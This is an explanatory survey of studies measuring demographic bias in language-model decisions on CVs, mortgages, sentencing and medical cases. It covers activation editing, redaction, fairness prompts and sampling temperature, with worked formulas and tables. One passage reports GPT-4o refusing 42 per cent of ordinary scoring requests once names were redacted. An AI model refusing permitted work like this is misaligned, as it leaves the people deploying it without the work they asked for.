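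The new test is stronger evidence for the direction of the gaps than for their size. It uses the same CVs as the original, so any peculiarity of those CVs would affect both tests, and it includes no models from 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found no significant gap, but they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair with minimal prompts.

### Editing the model's activations

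Because instructions did not always work, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. As a model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as its input. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and concepts often correspond to directions in that space. Activations for otherwise identical text about Black and White applicants therefore tend to differ in how far they lie along one of these directions.

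A model can hold demographic information internally even when its decisions look fair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations for two demographic groups and added it to the activations for individual prompts about credit. This changed decisions that had shown no disparity. However, a large enough addition might change any decision, so the result is better evidence that a model can use the information than that it normally does.

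Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point along the demographic direction. For race, the method has four steps at each layer.

1. Run the model on matched texts about White and Black people, and average the activations in each set. Call the averages r_W and r_B.

2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that a few numbers with very large values do not dominate. A tiny constant ε prevents division by zero:

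   d = (r_W − r_B) / (σ + ε)

   Then scale d to a length of 1. The result, u, is the race direction.

3. Find how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint:

   b = ½ (r_W · u + r_B · u)

4. When the model processes a real CV, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The dot product v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. The researchers calculated a second direction for sex and subtracted both corrections at every token in every layer. If the two directions overlap, each correction interferes with the other, so the result can miss both midpoints slightly.

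Suppose each average has two numbers instead of thousands, with r_W = (5, 6), r_B = (2, 2), and both standard deviations equal to 1. The difference is (3, 4), which scales to the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The White average lies 7.8 along this direction and the Black average 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3.

Suppose one CV produces the activation (4, 1) under the name Fatima Khan and (7, 5) under Emily Clark. The first lies 3.2 along u and moves forward by 2.1, while the second lies 8.2 along u and moves back by 2.9. Both end at (5.26, 2.68), so the later layers receive the same input for both names. Anything at right angles to u, such as information about the forklift licence, stays the same. Real names differ along more than one direction, so real activations would end up close together but not identical.

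A simpler edit would remove the component along u, setting every activation to zero on that scale. Karvonen and Marks found that this worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In the example, both averages are well above zero, while 5.3 lies between them.

### How well the edit worked, and what it cost

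The researchers took the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios and applied them to real CVs. They kept the anti-bias instructions in the prompt, so the results show only what the edit added to an instruction. The edit alone might do better or worse. The table gives the average racial gap before and after the edit, in points, and the favoured group.

| Model | Meta text | General Motors text and top 10% | Race suggested by college | Loss on MMLU |
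|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Black 11.6 → White 0.6 | Black 5.7 → Black 0.2 | Black 7.6 → White 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Black 2.1 → White 0.5 | Black 5.3 → Black 0.5 | Black 2.3 → Black 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Black 3.8 → Black 0.5 | Black 2.5 → 0.0 | Black 2.6 → Black 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Black 10.3 → Black 0.2 | Black 5.3 → White 0.6 | Black 7.6 → White 2.1 | 3.7 |

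For the third column of gaps, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added a line about the applicant's membership in a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, suggested a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory suggested a White one. All four models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges.

The edit used a race direction from an unrelated set of texts, and it removed most of the gap in all four models. This is good evidence that the models were responding largely to race, although a college can also signal prestige or region, which may explain part of the gap. It also means the edit can act on some information that remains after names are deleted.

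MMLU, the benchmark in the last column, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Three models lost about one percentage point or less. Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent, a considerable loss for an intervention meant to change only how the model treats race and sex.

The remaining gaps were at most 2.5 points when averaged over four instructions, but individual combinations of model and instruction reached about 5. Under the hidden-assumptions instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. In the college test under the strong warning, the same model favoured Black applicants by 8.6 points before the edit and White applicants by 4.5 points after it. Some of this could be chance because there were so few pairs, but a firm that uses one instruction needs the figure for that instruction.

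The edit also changed how many people the models approved. In simple prompts, no model's approval rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points. With the Meta text, Mistral's fell by 6.8 points and Gemma-3 12B's rose by 13.5. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. This fits Mistral's results, where the edit removed Black applicants' advantage by lowering their rate from 46 to 33 per cent, while White applicants' rate stayed close to 34 per cent.

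The explanation does not fit Gemma-3 12B. The model approved 48 per cent of White and 59 per cent of Black applicants before the edit, and 67 per cent of both afterwards. Closing the gap alone would not raise both groups above the higher starting rate, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. With the General Motors text and a demand for the top 10 per cent, its approval rate rose from 59 to 74 per cent.

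None of these measures shows whether an edited model still identifies the better applicant. To find out, the firm would have to test the model with and without the edit on pairs like those used by Castleman and colleagues, in which one applicant is clearly more qualified.

### A race subspace that did not travel

Internal edits do not always transfer to new prompts. Nguyen and Tan, whose instructions made Gemma 2B reject everyone, also tried an internal edit on the same small models. They trained a search to find the part of an activation that made race affect the decision, a more elaborate method than averaging texts about different groups.

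The search works by swapping. Take two applicants, a source s and a target t, with different names and qualifications. Keep most of the target's activation H(t), but replace the part that lies in a candidate subspace R, a set of several hundred directions, with the source's:

H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

Here P picks out the part of an activation inside R, and P⊥ picks out the rest. If R contains exactly the information about race, the model should now decide as if the target had the source's name. The researchers can check this by putting that name in the text and comparing the two decisions. They adjusted R until the decisions agreed as often as possible, which for Gemma was 85 per cent of the time in admissions and 84 per cent in hiring.

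They then replaced each applicant's values inside R with the average over all races. BiasScore fell by 57 per cent in university admissions and 38 per cent in hiring, while acceptance rates rose by 5 and 2.3 points respectively. In admissions, Black applicants went from the lowest acceptance rate to the highest, by a few points. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method cut the score by 32 per cent in admissions but failed in hiring.

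Deleting the subspace was less dependable than averaging it. In admissions, deletion reduced Gemma's BiasScore from 13.54 to 2.60, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant. Deleting 500 random directions, about a quarter of the 2,048 available, also made the model reject every applicant. A subspace that large is likely to contain information the model needs for other purposes.

The subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also worked for hiring, where BiasScore fell from 7.28 to 2.67 and acceptance rose slightly. It failed on bulleted lists, where acceptance fell from 41 to about 4 per cent. BiasScore alone would not have revealed this failure, because it improved from 9.50 to 3.11.

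Gemma admitted White applicants most often when only names suggested race, but when the profile stated race, it admitted 19 per cent of White applicants and 57 to 71 per cent of the other groups. The edit reduced this gap sharply, but so did averaging the model's entire activation at that layer, which makes no attempt to isolate race. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the race subspace still represented race in the new prompts.

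Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and derived their directions from invented scenarios, partly to test whether an edit would work on unfamiliar text, and it did. They used much larger models, one direction for race instead of 500, and an edit at every token and layer instead of at a single point. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer, and no experiment has varied them one at a time on the same model. A deployer should therefore retest an edit whenever the prompt changes, as it would an instruction.

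### Side effects, and who can make an edit

Other studies of internal edits also report both gains and side effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models continue a text in its original dialect or switch to standard English. Activation steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction, beat prompting on every measure of bias in all six models, and it also beat a light form of fine-tuning. But it reduced one measure of the preference for standard English by only 7 to 21 per cent.

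Editing a model more heavily does not always reduce its bias further. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switched off individual units that responded differently to demographic details. As more units were switched off, the bias did not fall steadily and at some points changed direction. The method selected units by the size of their response and ignored which group each one favoured, so it could remove units that were offsetting one another.

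*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that an edit aimed at one characteristic can also worsen bias on another. Karvonen and Marks measured only race, as Black or White, and sex, as male or female. Disability would need particular care because Wang and colleagues found that post-training in Olmo 3 had shifted the internal effects of race and sex in favour of Black and female candidates, but the effect of disability against disabled candidates. Neutralising race and sex would leave the disability penalty in place.

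All these methods require access to a model's activations while it runs, which in practice means having its weights. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but they tested the edit only on the open-weight Mistral and Gemma models. A provider could build such an edit into its own model, but customers who only send prompts and receive text have no way to apply one.

If the logistics firm ran Mistral Small on its own computers, it could calculate the directions without retraining the model and add the correction to the software that runs the model. It would need an engineer to modify that software and new directions for each new model. The firm could also use the directions to test the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gradually shifts a model's activations from masculine to feminine, or varies the strength of a racial signal, and records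 how the model's decisions change.

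## Does hiding demographic details help if other details reveal them?

Deleting names and pronouns removes only the bias that they cause. In one hiring test, deleting names removed almost all of the models' preference for women, but the name was the only difference between those CVs. Real applications also differ in wording, languages, hobbies and addresses. Models can respond to all of these, and instructing them not to doesn't work reliably.

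### What the software deletes and what it misses

A firm has to list identifiers before it can remove them. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, includes a short list of direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and home addresses. Its longer list adds race, sex, date of birth, occupation and educational attainment, among others. The logistics firm could apply the short list to its CVs and lose little useful information, but applying the long one would remove much of what a recruiter needs.

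Photographs and dates of birth often have their own fields, which software can drop. Names in running text are harder to catch. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured how often tools miss names in real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report without names, race or skin colour. The researchers' own tool, bc2, uses a language model to prepare that version. The tool has to delete "Will" when it is a name but not a verb, and "black" when it describes a person but not a car.

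The researchers counted a tool as failing on a report if it left in even one name. Across 1,067 reports, Microsoft's Presidio failed on 71.3 per cent, OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 66.6 per cent, OpenAI's GABRIEL on 22.8 per cent and bc2 on 2.1 per cent. The researchers had improved bc2 using the same reports, so it may do worse on new ones. Police narratives can run to thousands of words and mention many people, so tools have more chances to miss a name than they would in a CV.

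### When the name is the only difference

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared the same models on named and redacted CVs. The researchers combined 60 Japanese-format CVs with 12 pairs of male and female names, and the models scored each version from 1 to 10. With names visible, CVs with female names scored 0.139 points higher than those with male names. Redaction cut that advantage by 0.135 points. An instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender cut it by only 0.023 points, and the interval for that change includes zero.

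The test's design guaranteed that redaction would succeed, because OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught every name and this left the male and female versions of each CV identical. Models still gave the two identical texts different scores 17 per cent of the time, even at a temperature of 0, but those differences were noise. The more useful result is that redaction did not noticeably raise or lower scores in general.

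Redaction also caused unexpected refusals. When a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison. A firm that redacts names therefore needs to count refusals as well as compare scores.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied more than the name on CVs. They gave each CV a header with a name, title and pronouns, and added stereotypical descriptions. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The work history, education and skills stayed the same.

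For 300 of the CVs, the researchers also swapped the headers, putting a man's name with the female-coded wording and a woman's name with the male-coded wording. This let them split the gap in estimated salary into two parts. The table shows the results when the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter. Figures are percentages of the average estimate for women, and positive figures favour men. A dagger marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

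| Model | Total gap | Due to the header | Due to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62% | −0.41%† | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek | 2.50% | 1.47% | 1.03% |
| Llama | 3.67% | 1.33% | 2.34% |
| Mistral | 3.67% | 1.19% | 2.48% |

If deleting the header removed only the part of the gap due to the header, about 40 per cent of DeepSeek's gap and two thirds of Llama's and Mistral's would remain. But Keita and colleagues swapped headers rather than deleting them, and a model might rely more on the wording when there is no name. However, a language model wrote most of the descriptions to fit stereotypes, so the wording of real CVs may differ less between groups.

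A second prompt told the model to act as a senior HR expert with fairness training. With this prompt, the header had a detectable effect only in Llama, but the wording still gave men an advantage in all four models.

### How a model can infer a deleted trait

Several weak clues can add up to a confident guess. If the clues are independent, the odds multiply:

odds after reading = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

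Each ratio shows how much more common a clue is in one group than in the other. Suppose half the logistics firm's applicants are women, and netball is four times as common on women's CVs as on men's, baking twice as common and volunteering at a day-care centre one and a half times as common. The odds that a CV with all three belongs to a woman are then 12 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance. These clues can affect a model's answer even if it never explicitly infers that the applicant is a woman.

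Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested which demographic clues matter. They collected 100 job adverts in Singapore and generated one neutral CV for each. They then made 40 more versions of each CV, five for each of eight groups, by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. This gave 4,100 CVs, none of which contained a name.

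Languages revealed ethnicity, and leisure activities revealed gender. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missing members of a group and wrongly labelling others as members, and equals 1 when every guess is right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with all the details present and 0.130 with none of them. With languages alone, its accuracy was again near-perfect.

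The same model scored 0.474 for gender when it saw only languages. Adding school activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. The details were deliberately stereotypical, such as Malay dance or building custom PCs, so ordinary CVs would probably reveal less. Human volunteers also identified almost every group when they saw all the details.

Word choice can reveal gender even when the content does not. In Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, language models wrote German CVs from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, using 40 different names. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Guessing would identify the gender of the deleted name half the time, but a simple classifier trained on the remaining words did so for 82.5 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's CVs and 87.7 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

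The main clue to gender was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), which models used more often for women. The classifier could barely predict whether the name was German or Turkish. A CV written by a chatbot may therefore still hint at the applicant's gender after the firm's filter removes her name. However, the classifier was trained to detect such hints, and a screening model might not react to them.

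Similar clues remain in other kinds of text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a model could infer demographic traits from conversational style after all explicit disclosures were removed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in gender and language style, with the same clinical content, altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

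Walia and colleagues measured how well each stage of redaction could hide a suspect's race in 1,445 police reports. Their measure is the chance that a prediction ranks a case with a non-White suspect above one with a White suspect from the same county. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available | Accuracy of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report without what California's law requires prosecutors to hide | 0.702 |
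| Report also without locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

Hiding only what the law requires left some predictive information beyond that in the basic facts, and hiding the extra details removed 43 per cent of it. These figures assume perfect redaction, because the researchers had a model rate clues in the original reports and then discarded the ratings for the clues that each standard would delete. The results measure prediction and do not show whether prosecutors treated anyone differently.

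### Do the remaining details change hiring decisions?

Tan and colleagues then asked 18 models to judge the CVs in two ways. In one test, a model compared each CV with its neutral version, which had no section on languages or interests, and it could declare a tie. In the other, it scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 100.

Models usually preferred the CV with added details, but how often they did so varied with the ethnicity those details suggested. In occupations where neither sex dominates, the versions associated with Chinese applicants won 64.8 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The figures were 60.8 per cent for Caucasian applicants, 59.3 per cent for Malay applicants and 58.0 per cent for Indian applicants.

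Across all jobs, the best-placed of the eight groups had a win rate 6.5 percentage points above the worst-placed, averaged over the models, though chance alone would produce some gap. The models also ranked the groups in largely the same order, which is stronger evidence. But every model received the same five sets of details for each group, so the shared order may reflect the activities listed rather than ethnicity. For example, a robotics club might suggest technical skill regardless of who lists it.

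To rule this out, Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with CVs that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese-associated version did best in all four models they tested. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. None of the adverts required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnically Chinese, so a model could still treat Mandarin as useful. The experiment shows that the languages listed on a CV affect the models' decisions, but it cannot fully separate ethnic preference from a judgement about language skills.

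Deleting names from CVs could make a hiring tool less favourable to women. When models scored CVs separately in Tan and colleagues' study, they ranked the versions associated with men above those associated with women in all four ethnic groups. Most tests that use names find the opposite. If a firm's tool favours both women's names and men's hobbies, deleting the names would remove an advantage for women and leave a disadvantage in place. The study did not include names, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

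#### Asking for a rationale

The researchers repeated both tests, this time asking the models for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict or score. The table shows the average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups, and how many of the 18 models improved or worsened. It also shows the distance from identical treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical treatment means a 50 per cent win rate in comparisons, and a tie for the top score among all 41 versions of a CV.

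| Measure | No rationale | With rationale | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap, comparisons | 6.5 points | 7.2 points | 9 | 9 |
| Group gap, scores | 6.3 points | 7.2 points | 8 | 10 |
| Distance from identical treatment, comparisons | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 |
| Distance from identical treatment, scores | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 |

All four averages got slightly worse, but none of the splits between improved and worsened models differs significantly from chance. Rationales therefore did not reliably reduce the gaps, and the evidence that they widened them is weak. A difference of one point out of 100 can break a tie for first place, so the large distances in the last row do not measure demographic bias.

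### Can an instruction replace deletion in mortgage decisions?

A deployer that leaves a proxy in the text can tell the model to ignore it. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using mortgage applications that described the neighbourhood but left out the applicant's race.

The researchers started with real US loan applications from 2023 that lenders had refused. Each came from an area where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30 per cent were Asian. For each application, they found a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. They then wrote a second version that changed only the area's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same.

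This produced 8,373 pairs from five states. Four open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters approved or refused each version under four prompts, making 267,936 decisions in total. The baseline prompt contained no fairness instruction. The general prompt required fair decisions that complied with US lending law. The explicit prompt stated that neighbourhood demographics "must not influence your decision or reason codes". The fourth prompt told the model that it was a compliance examiner and that any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics was illegal.

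The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the version from the minority area, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Baseline | Explicit order to ignore area | General fairness | Compliance examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
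| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Llama-3.1 had the largest baseline gap, at 20.6 percentage points. It refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they appeared to come from White areas. Its gap was significant in all 15 combinations, compared with 13 for the finance model, 11 for Qwen and two for Mistral.

The explicit order cut Llama-3.1's average gap by more than half but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6 points. With the general instruction instead, Qwen's gap rose to 6.8 points. Assigning the role of compliance examiner widened the gap in both Llama models.

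The smaller changes may be noise. Agarwal and colleagues tested the gap under each prompt but not the change between prompts. The averages give every combination equal weight, including Black areas of California, which had only 44 pairs. One changed decision there moves a model's average by 0.15 points, so three or four such changes could account for Qwen's rise from 4.1 to 4.6. It is also harder to tell whether Llama-3.1 became fairer or simply refused fewer people, because the researchers published overall refusal rates only for the baseline.

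#### Why the reason "Other" matters

When a model refused an application, it also had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as debt, collateral or "Other". The researchers compared these reasons only in pairs where the model had refused both versions. Mistral had almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 2.56 for the matching versions from White areas. It chose "Other" for 51.3 per cent of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7 per cent of the White-area versions.

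Some of the added reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often for minority areas in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama-3.1 showed no such difference at baseline, but the difference appeared in ten combinations when the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore the neighbourhood. This was also the instruction that most reduced the gap in Llama-3.1's decisions.

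The general instruction made Qwen's reasons for refusals vaguer for Black areas of Illinois. The model chose "Other" in 68.1 per cent of these refusals, up from 61.1 per cent at baseline, while the share for the matching White areas fell from 46.2 to 41.7 per cent. With the instruction, the model also gave fewer reasons on average for Black areas than for White areas (4.39 against 5.21).

At baseline, the four models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority area in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 under the general instruction and 29 under the compliance role, but fell to 15 under the explicit order. The wording of the instruction therefore matters here too, although part of the change could come from the mix of cases, because each prompt left a different set of applications that the model had refused twice.

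A refusal marked "Other" is harder to contest than one with a specific reason. An applicant told she has too much debt can pay some off or show that the figure is wrong, but "Other" leaves her nothing to correct and an auditor nothing to check against the file. US lending rules also require specific reasons. A lender that compared only refusal rates would miss this problem, especially with a model like Mistral.

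#### How far the results apply

The prompts left out credit scores, savings and employment history because the public records do not contain them. The models may therefore have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file.

Agarwal and colleagues also sent every prompt in the same chat format, which was not the one used to train Llama-3.1, Mistral or Qwen. The models answered in the required form, but they may have given less weight than usual to the system message, which contained the fairness instructions. The test may therefore understate the effect of such instructions. The researchers did not test large or proprietary models, which lenders are more likely to use.

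They also did not test deleting the two neighbourhood lines. Doing so would have made the versions in each pair identical and necessarily closed the gap, as redacting names did in the Japanese test. A lender has little reason to show a model the percentage of minority residents, so it would lose almost nothing by deleting that line. The property's address can reveal the same information, but deleting it would lose more because it also helps to establish what the house is worth.

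### What is lost when a proxy goes

Some proxies carry information that a decision needs. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* tested how well GPT-4 identified patients with unstable housing from 539 original medical notes and from de-identified copies. On the de-identified copies, GPT-4 missed more of these patients, although a larger share of those it flagged were correct. This happened whether the researchers altered the dates or kept them, so dates alone do not explain the loss. A hospital that used the model on de-identified notes to offer help with housing would reach fewer of the people who needed it.

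Walia and colleagues argue for keeping a victim's exact words in police reports, even when the dialect suggests the victim's race, because a prosecutor needs an accurate account. They also point out that hiding race does not prevent assumptions about it. If most suspects in a county come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every suspect whose race is redacted does too, and treat them all more harshly.

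The logistics firm faces the same choice with CVs. Hobbies are rarely relevant to warehouse work, so the firm can delete them. Languages reveal ethnicity more clearly than anything else in Tan and colleagues' CVs, but a dispatcher may need Polish or Urdu to talk to drivers. The firm could replace the list with a line stating whether the applicant speaks a language the job requires. It could also keep an applicant's degree and grade but delete the name of the college. That would address the bias Karvonen and Marks found on CVs without names, where models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

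After removing identifiers, the firm cannot test its tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, because the redacted versions would be identical. It needs pairs that differ in the details it has kept, such as languages, neighbourhoods or writing styles. Pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified would show whether the deletions had removed evidence the model needs.

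## Do temperature and other sampling settings change the bias?

Changing the temperature can widen or narrow a demographic gap, but it doesn't change the underlying scores that produce the gap. In the few experiments that varied temperature, some models showed more bias at lower temperatures and others showed less.

### How temperature changes a yes-or-no decision

Sampling settings control how a difference in scores becomes a difference in decisions. With only two possible answers, the general formula for temperature becomes

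p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where p is the probability of "interview", d is the score for "interview" minus the score for "reject", and T is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies d and a high one shrinks it.

Suppose a borderline CV has a d of +0.1 under the name Emily Clark and −0.1 under Fatima Khan, and a stronger CV has a d of +1.2 and +0.8 respectively. The table shows the gap in Emily's favour, in percentage points.

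| Temperature | Borderline CV | Stronger CV |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

At temperature 0, the model always selects Emily for interview and never Fatima when the CV is borderline, and always selects both when the CV is stronger. This setting therefore magnifies the effect of the name on the borderline CV and hides it on the stronger one, even though the name changes the score twice as much there.

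Across a whole pool of applicants, these effects can cancel out. Suppose scores are spread evenly from −5 to +5, and Emily's name always puts a CV 0.4 above Fatima's. At temperature 0, the name determines the outcome for the 4 per cent of CVs closest to zero. At temperature 1, the name slightly changes almost everyone's chances, and the overall gap is still about 4 percentage points. But the flip rate rises from 4 to about 20 per cent, because most flips happen by chance. A lower temperature would therefore make this tool more consistent without making it less biased.

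### Top-p and majority voting

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches p, then rescales what remains to 100 per cent.

This can change the gap abruptly. At temperature 1, the stronger CV has a 76.9 per cent chance of an interview under Emily's name and 69.0 per cent under Fatima's. If the firm sets top-p to 0.7, "interview" reaches the threshold on its own for Emily, so she always gets one. For Fatima it falls just short, so the model can still answer "reject" and her chance remains 69.0 per cent. The gap grows from 7.9 to 31 points. At a top-p of 0.6 both always get an interview, and at 0.8 the setting has no effect on either.

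These examples assume that the model writes only a one-token verdict. If it writes reasons first, the settings affect every word of those reasons, and no simple formula predicts the result.

A firm can also run the same request several times and take the most common answer, which acts much like lowering the temperature. With five runs at temperature 1, the stronger CV wins the majority vote 91.5 per cent of the time under Emily's name and 82.3 per cent under Fatima's. A single run at temperature 0.5 gives 91.7 and 83.2 per cent. Voting widens the gap between the names to 9.2 points, from 7.9 for a single run at temperature 1. With many more runs, this gap would shrink towards zero, while the gap on the borderline CV would grow towards 100 points.

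### What happened when researchers varied the settings

The largest changes appeared in computer code. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four models 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether someone is suited to journalism. Each task listed relevant attributes, such as degree subject, alongside demographic ones, such as gender. They ran the resulting programs on invented people who differed in only one demographic attribute, and counted a program as biased if the results differed. The table shows the percentage of working programs that were biased.

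| Model | Temp. 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 |

As the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, CodeLlama's share more than doubled and codechat-bison's halved. A plausible reason is that a model produces its most likely program more often at a low temperature. This increases bias if that program is biased and reduces it if not.

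Some of the published figures conflict. At a temperature of 0.4, 27.0 per cent of codechat-bison's programs were biased by age, but only 21.8 per cent were biased by any characteristic, including age. Claude 3 Haiku's figures at 0.6 have a similar problem. The contrast between CodeLlama and codechat-bison is too large to depend on one doubtful entry. However, all four models date from March 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

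Temperature made much less difference in *FAIRGAMER*, a test of video-game characters by Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025). A model playing a character offered discounts to customers, shared out action points within a team, or chose whether to cooperate with a rival, raid it or stay neutral. The other characters varied in occupation, race, age or nationality. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, averaged the decisions and calculated

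fairness score = 1 / (1 + log(1 + v))

where v is the spread of the averaged decisions relative to their mean. A score of 1 means that every group received the same treatment.

The study varied the temperature for only one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer DeepSeek models have since overtaken. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved the score by at most about 5 per cent, with the largest effect in the choice between cooperating, raiding and staying neutral. Rewording the prompt changed scores by up to 10 per cent.

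Even the small improvement may not mean less bias. At temperature 0, ten runs usually give the same choice, so two groups on either side of a close decision look completely different. At temperature 1, the two groups' averages move closer together, as in the borderline CV, although the underlying scores have not changed.

The Nepali study by Pandey and Chhetri (2026) seems to point the other way. They wrote pairs of sentences in English about Nepali society, one stating a stereotype and the other contradicting it, and asked seven models how strongly they agreed with each. On a sample of 405 pairs, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of pairs in which the models agreed more with the stereotype from 36 to 43 per cent. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 0.85 increased it from 36.4 to 41.4 per cent, and raising top-p further made no difference.

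Noise could produce the same rise. Random ratings would favour the stereotype in about half the pairs, so added randomness would push a figure of 36 per cent up towards 50 per cent even if the model's underlying bias stayed the same.

Pandey and Chhetri also had the models complete the opening words of stereotyped sentences. Between 74.0 and 75.5 per cent of the completions counted as stereotypical, a difference of about six completions in 405, with the peak at a temperature of 0.3. The classification is also doubtful. A completion was supposed to count only if its similarity to the stereotype exceeded 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22, which is impossible if three quarters of them passed. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old, and the test measured agreement with stereotypes rather than decisions about people.

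In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked models for prison sentences in real Chinese criminal cases, changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity or the judge's sex. In 12 models, the prison sentences changed more often at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, but fewer details had a statistically significant effect.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the added randomness may hide bias. More noise means a larger standard error, so a test can miss a gap it would have detected at temperature 0. They counted significant results rather than comparing the sizes of the gaps, so their finding does not show that the models were fairer at temperature 1. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

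*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) repeated its main experiments at a temperature of 0.7 instead of a deterministic setting, and the main disparities persisted.

### How much do answers vary from run to run?

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much medical decisions vary between identical runs. They ran each of 16 invented patients ten times and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. On their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same patient gave different decisions 8.7 per cent of the time.

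The rate was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution over controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Most of the variation came from a few close cases, and 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision had the same result in all ten runs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. The two smallest models had the lowest and highest rates, so a firm cannot guess the rate from a model's size.

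Bellibatlu and colleagues also derived how much a demographic effect adds to the flip rate. If p_A and p_B are the two applicants' chances of an interview, then

expected flip rate = ½ (f_A + f_B) + (p_A − p_B)²

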